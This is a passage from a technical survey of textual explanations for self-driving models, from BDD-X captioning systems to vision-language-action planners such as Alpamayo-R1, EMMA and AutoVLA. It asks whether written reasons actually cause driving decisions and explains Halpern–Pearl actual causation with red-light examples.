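This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In an invented example, cars are queued at a red light, and the controller puts 0.7 of its attention on the light, 0.2 on the queue and 0.1 elsewhere. If the generator puts 0.2 on the light and 0.7 on the queue, the divergence is 0.63. If the generator puts 0.6 on the light and 0.3 on the queue, it falls to 0.03.

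For comparison, the researchers also built a version that only rationalises. It has its own attention and no penalty (λ_a = 0), so it isn't trained to attend to the regions that the controller weighted. It still receives the predicted acceleration and change of course as information about what the controller did.

Even when their attention is aligned, the two networks may use the same region differently. For example, the controller may respond to a traffic light's pole while the generator describes the light's colour. The 2018 paper also omits the masking step that Kim and Canny had used to discard irrelevant regions, leaving it to future work.

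### One red light, from pixels to sentence

Suppose a car approaches a red light on an otherwise empty street, again with invented numbers. The software shrinks and stacks the last four frames, and the convolutional layers turn them into 240 vectors. Two of the grid cells cover the traffic light. The controller gives these two cells a combined 0.6 of its attention and spreads the rest over the lane markings and the road ahead. The combined vector y_t therefore consists mostly of features from around the light. The recurrent network outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared and no change of course. The process repeats ten times a second until the car has stopped.

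The generator then processes the whole clip. Under weak alignment, its own attention also falls mostly on the two cells around the light. It combines each image summary with the controller's outputs, −2 and 0. For the opening words it draws mainly on the moments when the car is slowing, and the most probable description is "the car slows to a stop". After the marker it produces "because the light is", then assigns a probability of 0.85 to "red" and 0.05 to "green".

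The word "red" could have come from the features of those two cells, which may contain the colour of the lamp. It could also have come from the value −2, because people who explain why a car braked at a light nearly always write that the light was red. A generator that had learned only this habit would produce the same sentence with the lamp covered. To tell which source it used, an engineer would have to change the light while holding the predicted braking constant.

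### Explanations from people who watched the video

The sentences came from Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), a dataset the same team assembled. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 40 seconds each and more than 77 hours in total, with over 26,000 annotated actions. The team hired workers who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker imagined being a driving instructor and watched the videos, pausing and rewinding as needed. They marked when each action began and ended, then typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another.

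The workers who wrote the labels had not been in the car and inferred the driver's reasons from the video. This makes the labels rationalisations in the sense defined earlier, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The labels also give likely reasons for what a human driver did, whereas the system is supposed to explain what a neural network did. If the controller brakes because of a queue and the worker wrote "because the light is red", training rewards the generator for mentioning the light and penalises it for giving the controller's actual reason.

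Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can collect human explanations of what the controller computed, so no true reference exists. They defend the labels by arguing that the visible scene usually shows the typical causes of human driving. This is reasonable for the human driver in the video, but it applies to the controller only as far as the controller has learned to respond to the same things. A user would want to learn from the explanation how far it has.

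The dataset also shows how much of a justification someone could guess without knowing the real cause. Two workers annotated each of 998 videos, and the researchers compared their sentences using CIDEr, a word-overlap score that gives more weight to distinctive phrases. In the 165 clips where both workers described the action in identical words, their justifications scored 200.7 against each other. Justifications taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 136.7. So a generator can score fairly high by learning how people usually justify an action such as stopping, without identifying the cause in the video.

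### What the 2018 results measured

The researchers scored the generated explanations against the workers' sentences, then asked people to judge the generated sentences for 250 video intervals. Three judges rated each sentence, which counted as correct if at least two of them rated it correct.

| Version | CIDEr, explanations | Explanations judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
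| Rationalising only | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

A general video-captioning model scored 53.4 on CIDEr. Alignment raised the overlap with human sentences, but the judges rated the three versions about equally. They marked 160, 156 and 165 of the 250 explanations as correct, and a difference of nine could easily be chance. The gap between descriptions and explanations is much clearer, as all three versions were right about what the car was doing more than 90% of the time but right about why less than 70% of the time.

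The researchers suggest that strong alignment did worse because the controller attends to places where something relevant could appear, such as a spot where there might be a stop sign. This helps with driving but may hinder the generator. If they are right, tying the text more closely to the controller can make it less convincing. One clip, however, favours alignment. The controller's attention fell on the vehicle in front, and the aligned versions produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising version produced "because it's turning to the right".

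The judges could check each explanation only against the video, not against the controller, so their ratings measure plausibility. They would have marked down a generator that correctly reported a strange reason for braking.

### Training text and control together

In the 2018 system, the generator had to work with image features that the controller had learned for driving. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, trained both tasks at once. A video transformer encodes 32 frames, and two separate output networks, or heads, use the result. One writes a description followed by a reason, and the other predicts the car's speed and course. The training loss is the sum of the two errors,

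L = L_control + L_text

so both tasks shape the shared encoder. On BDD-X, the CIDEr score for reasons rose from the 2018 system's 69.5 to 102.6. When Jin and colleagues removed the control head, the score fell to 89.7, which suggests that learning to predict the car's motion helped the encoder pick out what the text needed.

Judges rated 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons correct, compared with 66.0% for the 2018 system. These figures are not directly comparable, because ADAPT's judges saw each reason next to the correct human description of the action, while the earlier judges saw the reason alone. When the judges saw ADAPT's own description and reason together, they rated 82.7% correct.

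A shared encoder does not guarantee that ADAPT's text and control heads produce consistent outputs. The text head receives only the video features, whereas the 2018 generator received the controller's predicted acceleration. Either ADAPT head can also run without the other. ADAPT could therefore write "the car is stopping" while its control head predicted a steady speed.

### Large language models take over the writing

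ADAPT can produce only a description and a reason. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *DriveGPT4* to answer a passenger's other questions as well. They connected a video encoder to LLaMA 2, an open large language model, and trained the system to output the next speed and turning angle as text. They turned the BDD-X labels into about 16,000 question-and-answer pairs, using a worker's justification as the answer to a question such as "Why does this vehicle behave in this way?"

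ChatGPT wrote another 40,000 pairs. It worked without the videos, using the BDD-X sentences, the recorded speeds and turning angles, and boxes that an object detector had drawn around cars and pedestrians. These extra answers are therefore a second layer of rationalisation, because a language model is elaborating on an onlooker's account.

In one of the paper's examples, a car is moving at 2.15 metres per second as it stops at a red light. DriveGPT4 outputs "The car slows down to a stop", then "since the light ahead became red", then a next speed of 2.09 and a turning angle of zero. The video shows a human driver who was already stopping, so the sentence explains that person's action, while the model's own decision consists of the two numbers. The model outputs the numbers after the sentence, so the sentence could have influenced them, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

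Xu and colleagues report a CIDEr score of 98.7 for justifications, against 80.0 for ADAPT. Much of that lead probably comes from limiting every model to eight frames. In Jin and colleagues' own tests, ADAPT scored 83.7 with eight frames and 102.6 with 32. Some BDD-X labels do not match even the human driver's actions, and Xu and colleagues removed samples in which the recorded controls contradicted the text.

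Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Driver*, added a memory of past cases. Their system converts the current video and recent control signals into a single vector, finds the two most similar cases in the BDD-X training set, and puts them in front of the language model together with their human explanations. To decide what counts as similar, the team trained the vectors on triples of cases with the loss

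max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

where a is a case, p is one with similar explanatory text, n is one with dissimilar text, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once p is closer to a than n is, by at least m. A new red-light stop should therefore retrieve earlier red-light stops, along with sentences about red lights.

With retrieval, the CIDEr score for justifications rose from 58.9 to 109.1. The typical error in predicted turning angle fell from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees, but the error in predicted speed rose from 0.67 to 0.69 metres per second. The explanations became far more like human ones, but the prediction of speed, which is what matters when a car stops at a light, did not improve. Yuan and colleagues describe the explanations as introspective and faithful because the retrieved examples pair text with control signals. The experiments don't establish this, since a model could also score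 well by adapting the two retrieved sentences.

The score of 109.1 is also higher than the 97.5 that pairs of BDD-X workers scored against each other when they had marked roughly the same time interval. The comparison is loose because the two scores come from different sets of clips. Still, a model that matches the reference sentences better than a second person does has probably learned the workers' phrasing, and isn't necessarily better than people at finding causes.

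That learning transferred poorly to another country. Yuan and colleagues tested their system on 58 question-and-answer pairs from London, where a professional driving instructor had narrated the drives. Its justifications scored 17.1 with retrieval and 4.7 without it, while ADAPT's scored 8.6. The roads, the style of English and the conventions of the commentary all differed from BDD-X, so the drop doesn't show how much of the failure was visual.

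### Commentary from the driver's seat

Labels can also come from the driver, as in the London recordings. In commentary driving, a driver says aloud what they observe, how they assess it and what they intend to do. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded a driving instructor doing this and found that the comments followed a regular order, with observations first, then plans, then general remarks. They used a transparent tree-based method to generate explanations in the same style. Human judges found the explanations for stopping and moving off more intelligible and plausible than those for lane changes.

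In *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) criticise BDD-X because its labels were written after the drive and give no insight into the driver's real decisions. They instead use data from the Sense–Assess–eXplain (SAX) project, which recorded 9.5 hours of London driving with live commentary. Annotators marked the road users in each scene and how much each had influenced the driver, using the commentary and their own judgement. Software then turned these annotations into standard sentences such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane", where "ego" means the car with the camera.

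Kühn and colleagues trained their own implementation of the 2018 system on each dataset. Its explanations scored 41.1 on SAX and 0.33 on BDD-X using BLEU, another measure of word overlap. They suggest that more realistic labels may have helped, but SAX sentences are also much easier to reproduce because they follow a fixed pattern and use a vocabulary of just 34 words.

Kühn and colleagues also made the generator predict each word's part of speech, and penalised it for producing padding or misplacing the markers that structure a sentence. The explanation score on BDD-X rose from 0.33 to 2.53, which they present as a 7.7-fold improvement on the state of the art. However, Kim and colleagues had reported 7.3 for their own 2018 system on a version of the same measure. Kühn and colleagues had access to only 70% of BDD-X and used different scoring software, so the 7.7-fold gain is over a weak copy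 of that system.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, used live commentary on a commercial scale. Its September 2023 press release, *Robot car talk*, introduced LINGO-1, a model trained on what expert drivers said as they drove. The drivers gave reasons such as a car merging into their lane, and followed set protocols to keep the commentary uniform, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*. LINGO-1 could comment on a scene and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Fortune (2023) reported that it was about 60% as accurate as a human.

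Wayve called LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that its output did not control a car. The company also wrote that the model could explain which factors had affected its driving decisions, but the training data supports a narrower claim. The model was trained on drivers' own words, which are better evidence about those drivers than a stranger's guess, although people can also be wrong about why they braked. Because these words describe a human's reasons, a network trained on them learns to talk like a good driver, regardless of what the driving software is responding to.

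Eye tracking can show what drivers looked at without requiring them to describe it. Kim and colleagues proposed using it in 2018, and *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) introduces DAAD-X, a dataset of 1,568 short clips with separate labels for the car's situation and the driver's gaze. If the driver looked at the mirror just before the car slowed, a label that mentions only the traffic light may be incomplete. Gaze data, too, helps explain the human driver's actions but not the network's.

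### What replaced the commentators by 2026

By 2026, most new work had moved from captioning to vision-language-action models, many of which write their reasoning before they output a trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a move from using language as annotation to using it as scaffolding for action. It argues that researchers should judge such models by whether the language improves the driving, because plausible wording alone is weak evidence. Wayve made the same move when it followed LINGO-1 with LINGO-2, a closed-loop model whose outputs drive the car. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) cites the company's claim that LINGO-2 was the first closed-loop vision-language-action model on public roads.

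The training data also changed. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) traces a sequence from BDD-X to question-and-answer datasets and then to step-by-step reasoning about perception, prediction and planning. Longer explanations introduced new faults. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) finds that existing reasoning datasets often describe the action vaguely, list things in the scene that did not affect the car, or cite causes that appear only later in the video. For example, an annotator who has seen the whole clip might attribute early braking to a pedestrian who had not yet stepped into view. A model trained on that label would learn to name causes it could not detect. *Alpamayo-R1*'s own dataset ties each explanation to one driving decision and allows only causes that were visible beforehand.

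Captioning research continues on a smaller scale, and BDD-X is still a standard benchmark. *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses the BDD-X sentences as a realistic proxy for driving commentary, although the people who wrote them were not driving.

*CASCADE* (2026) notes that developers now generate most reasoning data automatically to get enough of it, and provides 2,066 annotations by human experts as a reference for checking both generated labels and model outputs. The annotations record every road user and object in the chain of causes behind the car's behaviour, and how each changes over time. Researchers can therefore check a sentence about a red light against a detailed account of the scene. But the experts, like the BDD-X workers, were interpreting a recording, so a match with their account cannot confirm that a driving network braked for the reason they gave.

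## What changes when the agent writes its reason before choosing a path?

Kim and colleagues' text generator explained braking that the controller had already computed, so its sentences could not affect the car. A vision-language-action model can instead write a reasoning trace first, which is text about the scene and what to do, and then use that text as one of its inputs when it computes the trajectory. The sentence "The light is red" could then help to stop the car. But the model still has the camera images when it computes the trajectory, so it might stop the car without the sentence.

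### Two sources for one trajectory

Let o be everything the model observes, including the camera frames, the car's recent motion and any route instruction. Let z be the text and a the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process as two draws. The model samples a text from p(z | o), then a trajectory from p(a | z, o). The probability of getting a particular pair is

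p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

This factorization holds for any two outputs, and p(a | o) p(z | a, o) would be equally correct. It describes these models in particular because they generate the text before they compute the trajectory.

The last factor contains both z and o, so the text can influence the trajectory but doesn't have to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models face the same red light. Each writes "the light is red" with probability 0.98 and "the light is green" with probability 0.02. Model A relies on its text, and stops with probability 0.95 after writing "red" but only 0.10 after writing "green". Model B takes the colour from the image, and stops with probability 0.95 after "red" and 0.94 after "green". The overall chance of stopping is

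p(stop | o) = Σ_z p(z | o) p(stop | z, o)

which comes to 0.93 for A and 0.95 for B. Someone who compared the sentences with the stops over many junctions would find almost the same record for both models, although only A's words control the car. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as replacing "red" with "green" in the text while leaving the image alone.

Ordinary training doesn't determine which kind of model results. Each training example combines a scene with a text and a trajectory that are meant to agree. The network can reduce its error by learning to brake in response to the word "red", the red pixels or both.

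A designer could make the action depend only on the written reason by removing o from the last factor, leaving p(a | z). The reason would then have to include everything the planner needs. "Stopping because the light is red" doesn't give the distance to the stop line, so a planner that received only that sentence couldn't determine how hard to brake.

### How the words reach the planner

In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) split the decision into linked questions about what is in the scene, what other road users may do and which actions are safe. As their model answers them, software adds each answer to the later questions that depend on it. At a red light, the answer to "What are the important objects in the current scene?" becomes context for the question about safe actions. The model then condenses the answers into a behaviour sentence, which puts the car's speed and steering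 each into one of five categories.

A separately tuned copy of the model turns the image and the behaviour sentence into a trajectory. It does not receive the earlier answers. An answer such as "The light is red" can therefore affect the path only by changing the behaviour sentence, for example to "driving slowly", and a stop sign would produce the same sentence.

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a driving model of the same name, which the self-driving company Waymo built on Google's Gemini. The model writes its reasoning and its trajectory in a single stream of text. It describes the scene, lists critical objects with their coordinates, describes what those objects are doing, and states one of 12 kinds of driving decision, such as "I should keep my current low speed". Then it writes the trajectory as coordinates in ordinary digits. Each new word or digit can depend on all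 the earlier text and on the camera images.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, also use one stream, but replace the digits with action tokens. A token is one unit of a language model's output, usually a word or part of a word. AutoVLA has 2,048 extra tokens that each represent a short movement (Δx, Δy, Δθ), meaning a change in position and heading. Zhou and colleagues obtained them by clustering vehicle movements, so that a sequence of tokens describes something a car can physically do. For T action tokens, the training loss is

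L_action = −(1/T) Σ_i log p(a_i | x_<i, C, I, S)

where x_<i is all the text and actions so far, C the camera images, I the navigation instruction and S the car's own state. The loss is low when the model gives the recorded movement a high probability, whichever of these inputs it used. A model that found the red lamp in C and ignored the word "red" in x_<i could score just as well as one that read the word.

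The planner in *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) receives a vector, s, instead of the language model's words. The language model answers questions about the scene and then produces a special planning token, represented internally as s. This vector can draw on the image features, stored history and the model's own answers. The planner, which is separate from the language model, converts s into a trajectory, p(a | s). Training pushes a probability distribution computed from s towards one computed from the recorded trajectory, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kim and colleagues also used to align attention maps.

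The answers can shape the vector s, but s can also carry information that the answers omit. For example, ORION's text might mention only the red light while s also encodes the traffic queue ahead. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, ORION completed 54.62% successfully, 19.61 percentage points more than the previous best system. This result reflects the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the written answers contributed.

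Wayve's LINGO-2 also uses one language model for driving and commentary. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turns camera images into tokens, and the language model combines them with the car's speed and route to produce a trajectory and a commentary. Wayve's announcement, carried in Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, describes the model as helping to "explain and determine" driving behaviour. A shared model makes it easier for commentary and driving to agree, but they could agree only because both come from the same internal features. The commentary can affect a trajectory only if the model produces it before that trajectory is final.

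*Counterfactual VLA* puts the text between a draft plan and a final one. The model lists its intended actions for successive time intervals, reasons about their consequences, and revises them before driving. For example, if the draft keeps a steady speed towards a red light, the text could state that the car would cross the line, and the revised plan could brake. A change between the two plans is more informative than a single trajectory, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the change, because the model uses the image again during the second pass.

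### Labels with one decision and an earlier cause

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from November 2025, was trained on much stricter labels than these earlier models. The team had found that existing labels were often vague about the action, listed irrelevant details or named causes that appeared only later. For AutoVLA, for example, a larger model wrote the labels after receiving the driver's actual action as a hint, so it was finding reasons for a known answer.

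The Chain of Causation labels in *Alpamayo-R1* have a fixed structure to prevent these faults. Each label contains at most one speed decision, from a closed list of seven, and at most one decision about sideways movement, from a list of eight. The speed decisions include following the vehicle ahead, yielding to another road user, and stopping for a fixed constraint such as a red light. Causes don't come from a fixed list, but each must be visible in the two seconds before the keyframe, which is the moment the label describes. For most reactions to an event, the keyframe falls about half a second before the car starts to manoeuvre.

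Human annotators first identify possible causes in the two seconds of history. Then they watch the following six seconds, choose the decision the driver made, and write a sentence that uses only the causes they already identified, plus any route or traffic-rule information that applies. A second annotator checks the result. The annotators discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so their labels contain no explanations of bad decisions.

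The full dataset has 700,000 video segments, most of them labelled automatically. Software finds moments when the car's motion changes, for example from a steady speed to gentle braking. A large model such as GPT-5 then follows roughly the same procedure as the annotators, using the history to find causes and the later video and recorded trajectory to determine the decision. The team considers human-verified labels for about a tenth of the data essential.

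Here is how the rules would apply to a car approaching an empty junction. Suppose the light turns red 4.0 seconds into the clip and the driver starts braking at 5.0 seconds. For traffic lights, the keyframe is either half a second before braking or the moment the light changes, whichever is later. That puts it at 4.5 seconds, and the annotator may use evidence from 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. The label would be:

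| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speed decision | Stop for a fixed constraint |
| Sideways decision | None, because the car stays in its lane |
| Cause | Traffic light ahead, red, with a stop line |
| Reasoning trace | "Stop at the line because the traffic light ahead is red." |

This label cannot include a pedestrian who steps out at 5.5 seconds. If the driver had started braking at 4.2 seconds, a keyframe half a second earlier would fall at 3.7 seconds, before the light turned red. The keyframe would then move to 4.0 seconds so that the cause is visible.

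Under the checking rules, labels should preferably cite the immediate cause rather than background conditions. The rules give the example of a queue at a junction, where the label for a car that isn't first in line should cite the stopped vehicle ahead instead of the red light. This is more precise than "stopping at a junction", but the label names only one cause when either might have been enough to stop the car. Like the BDD-X labels, these labels describe a human driver's reasons, not the model's.

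### From a sentence to braking

Alpamayo-R1 writes its trace with Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA vision-language model trained on questions about physical scenes. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, then plans the motion from the internal values that the language model has stored for the images, the car's recent movement and the text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also describes the decoder as using both visual features and the stored reasoning. The colour of the lamp can therefore reach the decoder through the word "red" or directly from the image.

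The decoder outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair contains an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns). A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. For instance, braking at a steady 2 metres per second squared brings a car from 12 metres per second to a stop in six seconds, over 36 metres.

To generate the numbers, the decoder uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plan through a series of small corrections. During training, the software mixes a recorded plan a with noise ε:

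a_t = t a + (1 − t) ε

Here t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the finished plan. The decoder v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the plan, a − ε. When driving, it starts from new noise and repeats the step

a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ v(a_t, o, z)

For example, if an acceleration value starts at +1.5 and the right answer is −2, the ideal direction is −3.5. With five steps of δ = 0.2, each step subtracts 0.7, so the value goes from 1.5 to 0.8, 0.1, −0.6, −1.3 and finally −2. The text z and o are both inputs at every step.

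During training, the language model also learns to write trajectories itself, as 128 tokens, which lets it learn words and movements in one sequence. The car doesn't use these tokens when driving because they take too long to produce. When the team trains the decoder, they block its errors from changing the language model, so a badly planned stop can't teach the language model to write a more useful sentence. The team later uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the text and the trajectory agree more closely.

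### What the traces added to Alpamayo-R1

The NVIDIA team fine-tuned several versions of the model on the same video data. One outputs only a trajectory. Another first writes simple action words such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and the third first writes a full causal trace. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of the planned and recorded trajectories. The table gives the error over about six seconds for the best of six sampled trajectories. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the learned numbers in the network.

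| Model and test | Trajectory only | Action words first | Causal trace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| 3 billion, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| 0.5 billion, route given, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

The causal trace gives the lowest error in every row, beating the trajectory-only version by anywhere from under 2% to almost 13%. The largest gain is in the difficult scenes, where reasoning ought to help most. But action words alone account for about half of that gain, and for more than two thirds of the gain in the 3-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit can therefore come from choosing a rough action before working out the details, without stating a cause.

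Scoring only the best of six trajectories also understates the error, because a car can follow only one and nobody knows in advance which will match the human driver's. The single most likely trajectory from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the causal traces but not yet with reinforcement learning, was off by an average of 2.12 metres.

A model tested on recordings never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, so a low error there doesn't guarantee good driving. The team therefore also let the model control a simulated car in AlpaSim, which reconstructs scenes from real drives. The test used 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in which other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. The model with traces left the road in 11% (±2 points) of scenarios, compared with 17% (±3 points) for the trajectory-only version.

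Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. *Alpamayo-R1* presents this as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to less than one scenario out of 75, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 when close encounters that were not the car's fault are excluded. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that traces kept the car on the road, but very weak evidence that they prevented conflicts with other vehicles.

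The system also drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention. At one junction it produced a trace while it slowed for a red light, waited, and turned once the light was green. This shows that the system can run in a real car, but there was no trajectory-only car for comparison.

Writing the reason first slows each decision. On the graphics processor used for timing, the model took 99 milliseconds per decision with a 40-token trace and 29 milliseconds without one. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

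### Does writing reasons make a car drive better?

Other experiments also suggest that stating an action improves driving more than stating its cause. Hwang and colleagues tested the parts of EMMA's rationale on Waymo's internal dataset of 24 million driving scenarios. Describing the scene did not improve planning. Identifying critical objects improved it by 1.5%, and stating a driving decision improved it by 3.0%. Combining these two with a description of the objects' behaviour improved it by 6.7%. Software had derived the training labels for the decision from the human driver's actual trajectory. It is therefore unsurprising that stating a decision such as "I should slow down" helped, since it was a rough version of the trajectory EMMA was about to predict.

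EMMA planned about equally well whether it wrote its rationale before or after the trajectory. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a car short of time could output the trajectory first and skip the rest. A trajectory written first can't depend on a rationale the model hasn't written yet. If the result holds for other models, the benefit of rationales comes largely from training on them, which may teach the network to notice relevant objects, rather than from reading them while driving. Alpamayo-R1's comparison doesn't separate the two, because the version trained on causal traces also writes them when it drives.

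DriveLM's results are more mixed. On the nuScenes dataset, a version that went straight from image to trajectory had an average error of 2.63 metres. Adding only the behaviour sentence cut this to 1.39, but adding the full set of questions and answers raised it to 1.74. On 1,000 frames from Waymo's dataset, which the model had not trained on and which came from different cameras, the full set did best, with an error of 2.63 metres against 2.76 for the behaviour sentence alone and 2.78 for neither. Detailed reasoning may help more in unfamiliar conditions, though the difference here is small. The detailed reasoning also made the system slow, at about six seconds per frame.

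Manalu and colleagues describe a study by Song and co-workers, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and textual background information. The models could still plan well without the reasoning, and even without the images, but planned worse without the background text. Song and co-workers propose that generated reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of planning. Since the models could plan well without images, the test may have rewarded shortcuts that would also hide any benefit from good reasoning.

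KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving network that writes nothing and has 68 million parameters, less than a seventh of the smallest Alpamayo-R1 model in the table. It uses the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on eight processors with about 1,800 hours of public driving data, while NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of its own. The small network is still reported to outperform, in AlpaSim, both Alpamayo 1, the released model from the Alpamayo-R1 work, and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

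KE:SAI trains its network in stages to discourage shortcuts. In recorded driving, a car's current speed predicts most of its future speed, so a network can do well by continuing at the same speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI first trains the network to interpret images without the speed or the route. It adds the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third, where it hides all the points in about 75% of examples so that the network can't just follow them.

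This result shows that a network can drive well in AlpaSim without writing reasons, but the models differ in size, data, inputs and training method, so it doesn't show that reasons are useless. KE:SAI's training data also included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given it an advantage. NVIDIA's comparison is better evidence about the effect of writing reasons, because both versions came from the same base model and trained on the same clips. It suggests that writing reasons helps modestly, mostly in difficult scenes.

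Other design choices matter at least as much. In the NVIDIA team's own tests, increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the trajectory error by 11%, and using 20 times as much data cut it by 14%. Replacing trajectory tokens with the flow-matching decoder raised the average distance between at-fault incidents in AlpaSim from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, although the margins of error were wide. A developer interested only in driving quality could reasonably make these changes first.

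### Reasons only when the model needs them

If traces help mainly in difficult scenes, producing one for every decision wastes time. Luo, Li and colleagues argue in *AdaThinkDrive* that reasoning in simple scenes often adds computation without improving the decision. AutoVLA has two modes for this reason. In the fast mode, it writes a short fixed phrase saying that no reasoning is needed, then outputs the action tokens directly. It is also trained with reinforcement learning that penalises unnecessarily long reasoning.

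NVIDIA has taken the same approach with Alpamayo 2 Edge, introduced in November 2026. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model for the company's in-car computer. The model writes a causal trace only when needed. Reinforcement learning in simulation improved its driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without this training, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of the traces.

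Routine decisions then come without an explanation. For example, the car might stop correctly at a red light on an empty street and leave no record of why. A missing explanation is also hard to interpret after a mistake. If the model fails to detect a red light, it may treat the junction as an ordinary stretch of road and drive through without writing anything.

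## How can an agent work out which cause to name?

When a car stops at a red light, a pedestrian may also be on the crossing, the road may be wet, and the car in the next lane may be slowing. A sentence that mentions any of these can be accurate, but a causal statement has to name the ones that affected the decision to stop. In Alpamayo-R1, a language model trained on labels chooses which causes to name in the Chain of Causation traces. Other methods identify the causes by rerunning the scene in a simulator and recording when the decision changes.

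The passenger's question rules out some candidate causes. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". If the passenger asks "Why did you stop rather than drive on?", the cause to name is the red light. For "Why did you stop at the line rather than ten metres before it?", it is the empty lane ahead, since the light was red either way. A "why not" question, such as "Why didn't you turn right?", states the alternative explicitly.

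### When two causes are each enough

The simplest test for a cause is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the idea that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This works well when a car stops at a red light at an empty junction. If the light had been green, the car would have driven on, so the red light caused the stop.

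Now put a pedestrian on the crossing. Let L = 1 if the light is red and P = 1 if someone is crossing, and suppose the car stops for either:

Stop = max(L, P)

Suppose a car stops when the light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing. With a green light, it would still have stopped for the pedestrian, and with an empty crossing, it would still have stopped for the light. The but-for test therefore finds that neither caused the stop. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it.

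Halpern and Pearl address such cases in *Causes and Explanations* with a theory of actual causes, the causes of one particular event. They describe the event with equations like the one above and apply the but-for test while changing or fixing other variables. Their original definition lets an analyst remove the pedestrian (P = 0) and then test the light. The stop now depends on the light, so the red light is a cause. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian is also a cause.

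Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter, because it lets the analyst fix other variables only at the values they actually had. X = x is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and if, for some other value x′ and some set of variables W with actual values w,

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬outcome

This means the outcome disappears when X changes to x′ and W stays as it was. X must also contain nothing unnecessary. Testing the light alone must leave the pedestrian in place, so changing only the light doesn't prevent the stop, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and the accurate sentence is "Stopping because the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing".

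The answer also depends on how the planner works. Suppose it checks the light first and looks for pedestrians only if the light is green. Let D record whether the pedestrian check triggered a stop. The light is red, so the check never ran and D = 0. With D held at 0, the car would drive on if the light were green, so the red light alone is the cause. An onlooker would see the same scene as before, and the but-for test still finds no cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that closely related models can give different causes. Nobody can write readable equations for a large neural planner, so researchers run simulations instead.

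### Using the planner's own search

Some planners already simulate possible futures to decide how to drive. IGP2, a planner by Albrecht and colleagues, predicts where other vehicles are heading and then uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries different manoeuvres in many simulated futures and increasingly favours those that earned high rewards. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) introduces XAVI, a system that answers contrastive questions from the record of this search.

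XAVI turns the record into a Bayesian network, which breaks one complicated probability into simpler links. Leaving out the variables for how each simulated run ended, the network is

p(G, T, M, R) = p(G) p(T | G) p(M | T) p(R | M)

where G stands for the other vehicles' destinations, T for their trajectories, M for the manoeuvres of the ego vehicle (the car whose behaviour needs explaining), and R for its rewards, such as a short travel time. The manoeuvre probabilities are counts from the search. If the planner chose a lane change on 30 of 40 visits to some situation, for instance, the probability is 0.75.

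When a passenger asks why the car didn't go straight, XAVI computes

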